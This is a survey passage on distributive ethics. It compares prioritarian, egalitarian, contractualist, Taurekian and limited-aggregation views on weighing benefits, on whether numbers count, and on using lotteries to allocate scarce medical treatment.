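Parfit also describes two hells that he thinks only prioritarians can rank correctly. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for a minute, which comes to a slightly larger total. The first hell is clearly worse, though neither contains any inequality. Prioritarians can explain this judgement by giving more weight to suffering in lives that contain more of it. (They would need a function other than Atkinson's, since these lives are below zero.) The example is less decisive than Parfit suggests, because an egalitarian who uses the mean rather than the total also ranks the first hell as worse. But adding a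 billion people who each suffer for ninety-nine years to that hell would raise the mean, and nobody would call that an improvement. O’Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses another case, which he credits to Otsuka, where prioritarians can explain an intuitive judgement and egalitarians seem unable to.

### Whether priority counts some people for more

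Parfit writes that, on his view, "we should not give equal weight to equal benefits, whoever receives them". On its own, that sounds like a rejection of equal worth. If e is 1, a small benefit to the worse-off person in the running case counts 3.5 times as much as an equal benefit to the better-off person, and someone might conclude that she herself counts 3.5 times as much as he does. Kirby discusses this charge in a note and cites Thomas Hurka, who had made a similar point about theories that favour the worst off absolutely.

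Kirby answers with the looser reading of "everybody to count for one", on which equal totals of good in two lives have equal value. The prioritarian formula fits this reading because it applies the same function g to everyone's level, so a life at 30 contributes g(30) whoever lives it. If she and he exchanged levels, his next unit would count 3.5 times as much as hers, whereas a weight based on caste would stay with the same person.

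A utilitarian could press the charge by insisting on the stricter reading, which counts every unit equally. Prioritarians can accept Nagel's remark, quoted by Parfit, that the value of a given quantity of suffering or happiness "doesn't depend on whose it is", even though it sounds like support for that reading. Parfit notes that utilitarians could add that the value doesn't depend on how well off the person is either. This separate claim needs its own argument, because equal worth only requires us to ignore *whose* benefit it is. Egalitarians escape the charge in the same way, since the gap in their formula is the same size whichever of the two people is better off.

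The charge fails against prioritarianism as Parfit and others hold it, though it would succeed against a version that let the weights vary between groups, for example by using a higher e for citizens than for foreigners.

### One person's choices under risk

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue against priority by asking how it handles a choice that affects only one person. Algander and Reisner (2016) restate their example in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*. A healthy young adult will soon develop one of two impairments, each equally likely. One makes it hard to walk more than two kilometres, and the other leaves her bedridden unless other people help her. She must choose a treatment before she knows which impairment she will get. Treatment A would improve the severe condition enough for her to sit up by herself all day, and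 treatment B would cure the slight one.

In surveys that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite, people choosing for themselves tended to be indifferent between the treatments, which suggests that the two benefits are about the same size. But when people chose for a group in which half would develop the slight impairment and half the severe one, they preferred to help the severely impaired half. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that a stranger may give a single patient either treatment but may not give the group treatment B. A prioritarian who weights benefits by people's final levels of well-being cannot draw this distinction, because treatment A helps at a lower level in both cases and so its benefit counts for more in both.

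Suppose the running case has only one patient, who is equally likely to end up at 20 or at 70. One drug adds 10 units if she would otherwise be at 20, and another adds 20 units if she would otherwise be at 70. Her expected level, the average of the possible levels weighted by their chances, is 50 with the first drug and 55 with the second. A prioritarian with e at 1 averages the weighted values instead and chooses the first drug, against the patient's expected interest. The egalitarian formula favors the second, because with only one person there is no gap between people. If L is above 1/6, the formula favors helping the worse-off person when there are two people, so it treats the two cases differently, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve think we should.

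Otsuka and Voorhoeve see a moral reason for the difference. A doctor who chose the second drug could tell the patient, if she ended up at 20, that it had been the best bet for *her*. Nobody could say that to the worse-off person in the original case, because treating the other patient had no chance of helping her. They accept Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. They argue that prioritarians make the opposite mistake by treating one person's possible futures as if they were separate people with conflicting interests.

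Parfit replies that when we choose for someone whose preferences we do not know, it is reasonable to be cautious and guard against the worst. He also thinks the distinction is hard to maintain. Suppose one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, and we don't know which is which. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. The second option is the better bet for each of them, but Otsuka agrees that we should help the one who is badly off. If Ted were not there, Tom would face the same chances. Parfit asks why "it was your best bet" should answer Tom's complaint when he is alone if it would not have answered his complaint when Ted was there.

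Otsuka responds that Tom has a different complaint when Ted is there. Tom can then object that someone already better off received a benefit that could have gone to him. Parfit thinks Tom's real complaint is that he was badly off and we could have helped him, a complaint he can make whether or not Ted is there. The two sides now disagree about whether complaints are essentially comparative, which is very close to their disagreement over levelling down.

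Algander and Reisner object that the argument begs the question by assuming that we may always do what is best in expectation for a single person, which prioritarians deny. They add that when people say what treatment they would choose for themselves, they are probably reporting what is prudent, which need not be what is morally best. This is a fair criticism of the claim that priority should have no weight when only one person is affected. It is less effective against a weaker claim that Otsuka and Voorhoeve also make, that priority should have *less* weight when the gains and losses fall within one life than when they fall on different people. Algander and Reisner reject that claim too, but they need a separate argument against it.

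Another reply appeals to autonomy. Agmon and Hitchens point out that a prioritarian can value things besides priority, including people's right to take their own risks. That would explain why one patient may get the drug with the better odds, since she would choose it, while no such choice can settle a conflict between two patients. Otsuka and Voorhoeve rule out this reply by stipulating that we know nothing about what the patient wants. Agmon and Hitchens answer that, without knowing her preferences, we can say how good each outcome would be for her only by assuming that wellbeing consists of a list of goods that benefit everyone, which many prioritarians reject.

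In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, Otsuka replies that Parfit stipulates that each unit of wellbeing is an equal benefit but never says what makes two benefits equal. Otsuka measures benefits by the choices that a fully rational and self-interested person would make between gambles. If she would be just as happy with a guaranteed level of wellbeing as with an even chance of 20 or 70, that level is 45 by definition. The numbers therefore already include any reasonable caution she has about ending up badly off, and a prioritarian who adds more caution on her behalf would be giving her something that she could not rationally prefer. On some other measure, such as years of life, extra caution might be rational. So anyone who proposes a value for e also has to say how the levels were measured.

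Segall (2014), in *In defense of priority (and equality)*, argues that prioritarians can keep their view despite the objection, but cannot then use levelling down against egalitarians. Prioritarians would sometimes choose an option that is a worse bet for everyone it affects, so it is awkward for them to complain that egalitarians see some good in a change that benefits nobody. Parfit would deny that his complaint was so general. He allows that an outcome can be in some way better without being better for anyone, as when a wrongdoer gets a deserved punishment, and says only that levelling down is not such a case.

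Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, argues that even if prioritarians overlook the unity of a single life, this is not straightforwardly an objection to priority as a view about distributive justice. The objection does not change the verdict on the running case, where two people compete and nothing is uncertain. It would matter in a hospital that used the same e to choose between patients and to choose each patient's own treatment, because the hospital would sometimes give a patient a drug other than the one with the highest expected benefit for her.

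### Measuring inequality aversion

One way to measure someone's inequality aversion is to ask what equal level for everybody they would consider as good as a given unequal outcome. Economists call this level the equally distributed equivalent. Otsuka and Voorhoeve give the example of someone who thinks that having two children at 70 and 30 is as good as having both at 45. The average in the unequal outcome is 50, so this person would give up an average of 5 units per child to remove the inequality.

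Even with that answer, whom this person would help in the running case depends on which formula we assume. On the prioritarian formula, the answer implies that e is about 1.2, and the worse-off person gets the treatment. On the egalitarian formula, it implies that L is 1/8, and the better-off person gets it. An estimate of e from a single question therefore depends heavily on the formula that the researcher assumed. Asking about the outcome with levels of 20 and 90 would help to tell the formulas apart, since the equivalent would be about 40 on the prioritarian formula and about 46 on the egalitarian one.

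How to interpret a value of e also depends on what was being distributed. A utilitarian who believes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that extra money does less for the rich, would rank income distributions exactly as the Atkinson formula does with e set to 1, without giving the worse off any priority. A value of e taken from questions about income therefore mixes a belief about what money does for people with a belief about whose wellbeing matters more. Using that value in a formula for wellbeing would count the belief about money twice.

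Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite studies from the 1990s in which people gave far more weight to the worst off when different people's health was at stake than when they were weighing risks within a single life. The philosopher Greg Bognar disputes this reading of the evidence. If the difference is real, asking people which gambles they would take for themselves will produce a lower estimate of inequality aversion than asking them to choose between patients.

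Health agencies already apply weights of this kind. The Netherlands assesses new treatments against a reference value of €20,000 per year of full health gained for fairly mild diseases and €80,000 for very severe ones, so a year for the most severely ill can count four times as much. This would correspond to an e of 2 if those patients were half as well off as the mildly ill, and to an e of 1 if they were a quarter as well off.

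In England and Wales, NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to fund, gives extra weight to treatments for patients who would otherwise lose a large amount of future health. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), reports a survey of a representative sample of the public, which found that people would start giving priority at a substantially lower level of severity than NICE does. According to OHE, NICE has explained little about how it chose its cutoffs and weights.

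Severity in this sense differs from a low level of wellbeing, because a patient who stands to lose many years of health may have had an excellent life so far. So we cannot use NICE's weights or the public's answers directly as values of e in the formula. Even a perfect survey would measure only how much priority people favour, and an agency that adopted their answer would also be assuming that the public ought to decide.

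## Comparing claims one person at a time, and whether numbers count

Utilitarians and prioritarians weigh benefits differently, but both add them up across people, so enough small benefits can outweigh almost anything one person could lose. Contractualists object to this adding and instead compare each person's objections to a decision, one person at a time. This raises the question of whether the number of people on each side matters.

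### Scanlon's test

According to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he explains that "reasonably" has no moral content of its own. You can reasonably reject a principle if you have sufficient reason to do so once you take other people's reasons into account. Equal worth means that when we compare these reasons, similar ones are equally important whoever has them. We can then tell anyone who complains that we took her objection as seriously as anyone else's.

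Scanlon's individualist restriction allows only objections that individuals can make on their own behalf. A person may object to what a principle would do to her, but not to what it would do to a group she belongs to or to the total wellbeing it would produce. In his best-known example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has mashed Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match will not end for another hour, and waiting would not make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's loss would come close to Jones's suffering. In the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted, perhaps in jest, that most people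 would agree.

Because the test applies to principles, a person's objection can depend on more than what she would lose on one occasion. Parfit imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. White seems to have the stronger complaint, so Parfit thought that Scanlon's view would require the gift. Scanlon replies that White's reason for wanting a principle that requires such gifts is weaker than it looks, because White would also have to pass the organ on to anyone who would benefit more.

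### Whose complaint is stronger in the running case

We can leave such wider effects out of the running case. If he gets the treatment, she can complain that she is at 20 when she could have been at 30. If she gets it, he can complain that he is at 70 when he could have been at 90. His loss is twice as large as hers, so he should get the treatment if only the size of the loss matters. If being worse off also strengthens a complaint, hers may be stronger.

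Scanlon is now inclined to agree with Parfit that how badly off someone would be without help can affect the strength of her reason for wanting it. But he doubts that we have a clear idea of a reason's strength apart from judgements about which reasons are sufficient. In *Should Losses Count?*, Voorhoeve tries to be more exact by examining an interpretation of Scanlon called the Complaint Model. He converts each level of wellbeing into its moral value with a function like the prioritarian g. A person's complaint against an option is the moral value she loses compared with the option that is best for her. We then choose the option whose largest complaint is smallest.

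When each option could benefit only one person, comparing the two people's complaints is the same as comparing the two terms that change in the prioritarian sum, so the verdict again switches when e is about 0.59. A contractualist therefore also has to decide how much being worse off matters, and she can't settle that by appealing to equal worth.

The two views can disagree when more people are involved. In Voorhoeve's example, 900 people around the coast of an island have a disease that gets steadily worse until they are treated, and each day's delay is equally bad. Doctors drive around the island on a one-way road and can treat one person a day. By the first route, they reach person 1 on day 1 and person 900 on day 900. By the second, they reach person 900 on day 2, person 1 on day 3, and so on until person 899 on day 901. Person 900 waits 898 days longer by the first route, while everyone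 else waits only two days longer by the second, so the Complaint Model favours the second. But the second route's waits run from 2 to 901 days instead of 1 to 900, so the wait at each place in the order is a day longer. Anonymity and the Pareto principle together therefore favour the first route.

Voorhoeve concludes that we should reject the Complaint Model. Adding up everyone's complaints would avoid this result, but it would turn the model into prioritarianism. A contractualist could instead defend the second route by arguing that a sorted list of waiting times leaves out how much each person loses. That defense would be compatible with equal worth, because the doctors would still take the second route if person 900 traded places with anyone else.

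### One life or five

In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek asked what we should do if we could save either five strangers or one other person from death. Each of the six would lose their life if not saved, so comparing the one with each of the five in turn favors neither side. Taurek concluded that we are not required to save the five. He said he would toss a coin, even if there were fifty people instead of five. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, interprets him as holding that we must still save somebody if the sacrifice to us is small, and that we may not save just one of the five when we could save them all.

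Parfit replied that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." But Taurek had already appealed to equality to reach the opposite conclusion. He thought a policy of saving the larger group would fail to show equal concern for each person's survival, much as a policy of saving people in order of IQ would.

Muñoz argues that equality supports neither Parfit's principle nor Taurek's over the other. He compares rules for rescuing people with rules for counting votes, where everyone in danger votes for their own rescue. Suppose we can save either Al or both Bob and Cait. Parfit's principle works like majority rule, so we must save Bob and Cait. Taurek's works like unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if everybody prefers it. Al prefers his own rescue, while Bob and Cait prefer theirs,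 so neither option wins and we may choose either.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which voters have which preferences.
- Neutrality: neither option gets special treatment.
- Decisiveness: there is always a result, even if it is a tie.
- Positive Responsiveness: if the options are tied and one voter shifts towards one of them, that option wins.

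Unanimity rule meets the first three conditions if we treat disagreement as a tie, but it fails the fourth. Suppose Al and Bob are in danger, while Cait is safe and has no preference. Majority rule and unanimity rule both produce a tie. If Cait is then in danger alongside Bob, majority rule breaks the tie in favour of Bob and Cait, but unanimity rule does not, because Al still objects.

Parfit therefore needs Responsiveness as well as equality. Muñoz sees no clear link between the two. A dictatorship seems unequal because one person's vote counts for more on account of who he is, and anonymity already excludes that. Other rules fail Responsiveness without favouring anyone. Suppose an option needs two thirds of the votes to win. If five voters split three to two, the result is a tie, and one voter can change sides without breaking it, yet all five have equal power. Unanimity rule even gives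 each voter the power to turn a defeat into a tie, which majority rule often does not.

The comparison with voting works only when everyone has the same amount at stake, because majority rule ignores how much each voter stands to lose. In Taurek's choice, all six people have the same amount at stake. Someone can count them equally and still think we may save the one instead of the five.

### Attempts to get from equality to numbers

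Frances Kamm and Scanlon both offer what Muñoz calls the balancing argument. If we may still save Al when Cait joins Bob, then Cait can complain that we are deciding exactly as we would if she were absent. Her life has the same moral significance as anyone else's, so her presence should break the tie.

This argument depends on Responsiveness, but nobody thinks that a person's presence must *always* affect the decision. If David is in the north and Elise is in the south with fifty others, Kamm thinks we should send the rescuers south, and moving Elise north would not change that. Kamm needs the narrower claim that each person must be able to break a tie, which Taurek denies. Taurek can add that Cait's presence does make a difference, since it would be wrong to save Bob and leave her behind.

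Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, raises two further problems for Scanlon's argument. First, a lottery weighted by group size would also let everyone's presence make a difference. Second, each person in the larger group has the same complaint whether we save one person instead of two or one instead of a billion, though intuitively the complaint should be stronger in the second case.

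Kamm's aggregation argument is harder to answer. By the Pareto principle, saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Bob alone. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Al alone, because the outcomes differ only in who survives. Saving Bob and Cait must then be better than saving Al. The argument uses only the Pareto principle, anonymity about outcomes, and the assumption that we can substitute one equally good option for another. Utilitarians, prioritarians and supporters of leximin all accept these premises, so they must save the larger group.

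Muñoz suggests that Taurek should deny that saving Al and saving Bob are *equally* good, and could instead call them "on a par", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither is better, but they are good in different ways, so a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. For example, someone choosing between careers in music and law might see neither as better, even after a small rise in the lawyer's salary. In the same way, saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Bob alone, but may not be better than saving Al, because Cait's survival does not make up for Al's death.

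This reply requires Taurek to give up anonymity as a condition on how good outcomes are, since he no longer ranks the two single rescues as equally good. He can still accept it as a condition on what we may do, because he permits us to save either group, whoever is in it. Muñoz points out that Kamm and Parfit also think different people's lives are not interchangeable.

Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman appeal to a different sense of equality. In their example, a commander has one soldier under fire at one outpost and five at another, and can get armour to only one outpost. If he could protect all six, he would owe them equal protection. Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman conclude that he should come as close as he can to giving everyone equal protection, by sending the armour to the five.

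Whether this is closer to equality depends on how we measure it. If we count the pairs of soldiers who are treated unequally, there are five whether one soldier or five get armour, and none if nobody does. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, is 5/6 if one soldier gets armour and 1/6 if five do. We could also write each outcome as a list with a one for each protected soldier and a zero for each unprotected one. The ordinary geometric distance from a list of six ones is then 1 if five get armour and about 2.2 if one does. But Taurek could use the largest shortfall that any soldier faces, which is 1 in both cases.

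Muñoz thinks the authors are really defending a duty to spread goods widely. He objects that equal worth does not imply such a duty, since utilitarians count everyone equally but don't think it is better to spread a fixed total of wellbeing among more people.

According to *Numbers without aggregation* (2023), the people in danger have a claim to a say in the decision, so rescuers should do what those people would decide if each had an equal vote. This view is closer to Kirby's Equal Authority than to equal worth. It also relies on Responsiveness, which, as Muñoz notes, the article treats as plausible without deriving it from impartiality.

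Zhang's own argument starts from how much we are willing to give up to save each person. If we save Al instead of Bob and Cait, we treat Al's life as important enough to justify letting two people die. Bob's life is equally important, and only one person would die if we saved him, because Cait would be saved too. So we should have more reason to save Bob, and he can complain if we are no more willing to save him than Al. He makes this complaint on his own behalf, and it gets stronger as his group gets larger.

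Zhang has given contractualists a good way to take numbers into account without letting anyone complain on behalf of a group. But Muñoz observes that Zhang assumes two deaths are worse than one, which Taurek would deny. Zhang can consistently assume this, since he rejects only the idea that totals directly determine what is right. His argument shows that contractualists need not agree with Taurek, though it gives Taurek no reason to change his mind.

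Parfit would let contractualists count numbers directly. *Responses* (Parfit 2017) describes a case in which doctors can give either one person twenty more years of life or a thousand people five more years each. Parfit argues that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle favouring the one, because together they would lose 5,000 years. In the posthumous essay *Improving Scanlon's contractualism* (Parfit 2021), he urges Scanlon to drop the individualist restriction. A contractualist who did so could still give everyone's reasons equal importance, so the restriction, like Responsiveness, needs support beyond equal worth.

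### Arguments from chances and consistency

Muñoz conjectures that no convincing argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count. *Save the Five* disputes this, starting from the premise that we should raise a person's chance of surviving whenever this makes no difference to anybody else. Suppose the roll of a die has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a large one, but nobody knows who is where. For each person separately, we can choose to save her if she is on the large island or to save her if she is on the small one. The first choice gives her a 5/6 chance and the second a 1/6 chance, so we should make the first choice for everyone, which amounts to sending the rescue ship to the large island.

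Taurek could agree but say that the case changes once we know who is on which island, because saving the five then no longer improves everyone's chances. *Save the Five* argues that this reply fails for rescues of strangers, the cases Taurek had in mind. If so, he would have to reject a very modest premise about helping one person, and Muñoz's conjecture would be in doubt.

Michael Otsuka argues that people who refuse to add up claims will choose inconsistently. Cohen describes Otsuka's example in *Don't Count on Taurek*. Four people cannot move any of their limbs, and we have three pills. Three of them would each recover both arms with one pill and gain nothing from a second. The fourth, Susan, would recover one limb for each pill she takes. Suppose we start by assigning one pill to each of the other three, then reassign the pills to Susan one at a time. Each time, somebody loses the use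 of two arms and Susan gains the use of one limb, so every move seems wrong. But when Susan has all three pills, she has the use of three more limbs than under the first distribution, and no one else has lost the use of more than two. The last distribution is therefore better than the first, even though each step towards it made things worse.

Kirsten Meyer replies that neither person has a stronger claim if they start out equally badly off and both would suffer serious harm. No comparison then favors either person, so there is no cycle. Cohen finds this hard to believe, because if Captain Kirk could save either Spock or Uhura from falling into lava, and Spock would suffer much more, surely Kirk should save Spock.

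Otsuka's example is a serious problem for anyone who always helps the person with the most to lose, but it is less clear that Taurek does this. Chapman points out in *Counting the Numbers Fairly* that Taurek called it natural to compare people's pains one by one, but said he was not arguing that he ought to spare whoever would suffer most. Cohen offers a revised argument meant to apply to Taurek as well.

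### Limited aggregation

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) begins with two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save the one person rather than spare any number of others a very minor harm. Supporters of limited aggregation try to explain both judgements. Scanlon had suggested that numbers matter only when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one, and Voorhoeve turned this idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims.

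Patrick Tomlin states the principle in *On Limited Aggregation*. A claim is stronger the more a person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We then choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength. The running case has only one claim on each side, so the verdict still depends on how much being worse off strengthens a claim.

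Voorhoeve says that my claim is relevant to yours if I would be allowed to put my own claim first. I may refuse to give up my legs to save a stranger's life, but I may not let him die to avoid a headache. Zhang objects that I might have solemnly promised to save your life even if it meant losing both my arms. I would then have to put your life first, but someone else deciding between us should still take the loss of my arms into account.

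Zhang proposes instead that the value of a life can stop a trivial interest from being a reason at all. He compares two people who each own a Rembrandt. One is struggling to provide for her family and sells the painting to a buyer who will destroy it. She may have misjudged how valuable it is. The other folds his up to steady a wobbly table, and has failed to understand what kind of value it has. Letting someone die to prevent headaches would be the second kind of mistake. This explains why there might be a line between relevant and irrelevant claims, but not exactly where it falls.

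Joe Horton argues that any such line leads to inconsistency. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart (2024) illustrates the problem with four kinds of harm: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. He stipulates that two harms of one kind matter as much as one harm of the next more serious kind, and that lost limbs are relevant to a death but lost fingers are not. Five lost limbs then outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. Now suppose the two choices are combined, so that we can help either the dying person and the hundred facing paraplegia, or the five who would lose limbs and the thousand who would lose fingers.

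The earlier verdicts suggest we should help the second group. But if we pair the harms differently, the first group wins both comparisons, because the death outweighs the thousand lost fingers and the hundred cases of paraplegia outweigh the five lost limbs.

Hart thinks we should reject the versions of limited aggregation that favour the second group. They would have us save one dying person rather than a thousand fingers, but switch sides if a hundred people facing paraplegia joined the dying person and only five people facing the loss of a limb joined the others. The remaining versions favour the first group, even though each half of it can lose on its own. Hart shows that every version must allow results of this kind, and he argues that they are tolerable because claims can interact. A football team can win although each of its players is weaker than his counterpart, if they play well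 together. The interaction here is easy to identify. In the merged choice, the lost fingers no longer count because they compete with a death as well as with paraplegia.

Tomlin raises a different problem, which is that equal claims can get unequal weight if we compare each claim only with those on the opposite side. Suppose one side has a death and a headache, and the other has a broken finger and a headache. The first headache may count, because it competes with a broken finger, while the second does not, because it competes with a death.

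We could avoid this by comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side, but the result seems worse. On Hart's figures, a thousand lost fingers outweigh five lost limbs. If a dying person joined the thousand, the lost fingers would be too minor compared with his death to count, and the five lost limbs would outweigh his death. Adding a dying person to the larger group would therefore make us help the five instead.

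Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends limited aggregation against Tomlin's objections. The unequal weights are easier to accept than the alternative, and they need not conflict with equal worth. The two headaches count differently because they compete with different claims, and this would be true no matter who had them.

### Three choices compared

The table shows what each view implies when we can either save one person from death or help a larger group. The people are all strangers with equally good prospects, and everyone in the larger group would otherwise die, lose an arm or have a headache, depending on the case. For a utilitarian, a million headaches outweigh a death that takes away forty years of life (about 350,000 hours) if each headache is worse than losing about 21 minutes of life.

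| View | One death or five deaths | One death or a thousand lost arms | One death or a million headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Save the five | Save the arms | Depends on how bad the headaches are, but enough of them would outweigh the death |
| Prioritarianism | Save the five | Save the arms, unless the priority is very strong | As for utilitarians, but it takes more headaches to outweigh the death |
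| Leximin | Save the five | Save the one | Save the one |
| Pairwise comparison with no tie-breaker | Save either | Save the one | Save the one |
| Taurek | Save either | The arms do not add up, but he does not commit himself to saving the one | The headaches do not add up, but he does not commit himself to saving the one |
| Limited aggregation (Voorhoeve, Zhang) | Save the five | Save the arms | Save the one |

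## Equal chances or the best expected result

Taurek's rescuer knows who will live and who will die, whichever group he saves. Doctors usually know only their patients' chances, and they can add chance by drawing lots. Equal worth does not settle whether they should. Suppose two people are both at level 20, and there is only one course of treatment, which would raise either of them to 30. Anonymity ranks (30, 20) and (20, 30) as equally good, so it gives no reason to prefer either recipient. We could toss a coin, as Taurek would, or give the treatment to whoever is nearer the door. Either procedure is consistent with equal worth. Many people still think the coin toss is fairer, and Peter Diamond used this intuition to object to Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism.

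### Fairness and the strength of claims

The philosopher John Broome has an influential explanation of why lotteries can be fair. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. For Broome, a person has a claim to a good only if someone owes it to her, perhaps because of her need, a right or a debt of gratitude, and not merely because she has an interest in being helped. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims should get equal satisfaction, and a stronger claim should get more than a weaker one, but the weaker one should still get something.

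Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. He could fairly pay them 10 and 30. On Broome's theory, paying them 5 and 15 would be just as fair, because each would still get the same fraction of what Romeo owes him. Broome thinks people ought to satisfy claims, but for reasons other than fairness. Wintein and Heilmann disagree, and consider it unfair in itself to give Abram less than his full 20.

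We cannot divide some goods in proportion to people's claims. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose, the only perfectly fair option is to give it to neither, as Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Since that would waste the dose, we often have good reason to accept some unfairness. A coin toss treats the patients equally in how we choose between them, though only one gets the dose. Giving the dose straight to one of them treats them unequally in both how we choose and what they get.

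In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one. He still thinks we should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good outweighs fairness.

### An equal lottery, a weighted lottery or no lottery

Suppose a hospital faces 1,000 choices, each between two patients who will both die without treatment, and can treat only one patient in each pair. With treatment, one would have a 0.6 chance of survival and the other a 0.5 chance. The hospital could always treat the patient with the better prognosis, or it could toss a coin each time. It could also hold a lottery weighted 6 to 5, which gives the patient with the better prognosis a 6/11 chance of treatment. The expected number of survivors would then be 1,000 × (6/11 × 0.6 + 5/11 × 0.5), or about 555.

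| Rule | Survival chance, better prognosis | Survival chance, worse prognosis | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat the better prognosis | 60% | 0% | 600 |
| Lottery weighted 6 to 5 for the better prognosis | 33% | 23% | 555 |
| Coin toss | 30% | 25% | 550 |
| Lottery weighted 6 to 5 for the worse prognosis | 27% | 27% | 545 |

Always treating the patient with the better prognosis saves 50 more people than tossing a coin, but it leaves 1,000 patients with no chance of treatment. A lottery weighted by prognosis saves only about 5 more than the coin toss. Under all four rules, two patients who exchanged prognoses would also exchange their chances of treatment, so equal worth excludes none of the rules.

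The last row shows that "equal chances" is ambiguous. A coin toss gives both patients the same chance of treatment, but to give them the same chance of survival, the hospital has to favour the one with the worse prognosis. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006) discusses an absurd way of equalising chances. A swimmer has a 10% chance of saving Smith if he tries and a 20% chance of saving Jones. He tosses a coin, and if it picks Jones, he ties bricks to his feet to lower his chance of success to 10%. Smith and Jones then each have a 5% chance of survival. Without the bricks, a lottery weighted 2 to 1 in Smith's favour would also equalise their chances, but at about 7% each.

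To choose a lottery using Broome's theory, the hospital first has to know what the patients have a claim to. Piller makes this point about age. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim to scarce treatment than the old, but if they only have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. The same is true of prognosis. If both patients just have a claim to treatment, the hospital should toss a coin, but if the strength of a claim depends on how much treatment would improve the patient's chances, the odds should be 6 to 5.

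Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery makes no sense when claims are very unequal. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, I need it to save my little finger, and a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger. A proportional lottery would give me roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, but Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving it to you without a lottery.

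Piller replies that Broome can agree. A weighted lottery is fair as a procedure, but it may give the good to the person with the weaker claim, and the weaker that claim is, the more unfair the result. When the claims are 51 to 49, skipping the lottery denies someone a 49% chance because of a tiny difference. When they are 90 to 10, skipping the lottery denies someone only a 10% chance and avoids the risk of a much more unfair result. Piller therefore favours a lottery only when claims are close, though he says this relies on an ethical judgement that Broome's theory doesn't supply.

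Lawlor reaches a similar view without relying on Broome. He finds it plausible to toss a coin when the chances of rescue are 19.9% and 20%, but not when they are 0.01% and 99.99%. *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* (Lang and Lawlor 2016) calls this kind of view pluralism, because it gives weight to both saving more people and giving each person a chance. Pluralists still have to decide how to balance the two when the chances are 60% and 50%.

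Some defenders of lotteries argue that choosing directly between patients treats some lives as worth more than others. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, answers that two people's lives can be equally worthy even if one has a stronger claim to a particular treatment, for instance because she would benefit more. He cites Broome's own remark that selecting randomly is not a way of affirming people's equal worth. This is a good reply to anyone who defends lotteries by appealing to equal worth, but it doesn't show that equal worth requires choosing directly.

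### Prospects beforehand and results afterwards

The hospital's patients might judge its rule differently before and after learning their prognoses. If each patient were equally likely to have either prognosis, always treating the patient with the better one would give everyone a 30% chance of survival, compared with 27.5% for a coin toss. They would all have reason to prefer the rule that saves more people. Once they learned their prognoses, the half with the worse one would have no chance under that rule.

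To judge a choice ex ante is to look at people's prospects beforehand, and to judge it ex post is to look at how things turn out. Contractualists have to decide which of these a person's objection should be about. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, criticises it and restates Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

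- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely but does nothing for the other 1,000, who have a known genetic trait. We know which children they are.

On the ex post view, we should choose vaccine 1. About 1,000 children would die with vaccine 2, and at least one almost certainly would. That child would have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. On the ex ante view, we discount each complaint by how unlikely the harm is, so vaccine 2 is best. If death is 0, full health is 10 and life with a paralysed leg is 8, vaccine 2 gives every child an expected level of 9.99. Both views prefer vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, because 1,000 identified children would be certain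 to die with vaccine 3.

Frick argues that if we cared only about one child, Ann, we would give her vaccine 2, and the same is true of each of the other children. Whatever happened, we could tell every child that vaccine 2 had been her best bet. Scanlon had previously held the ex post view but changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

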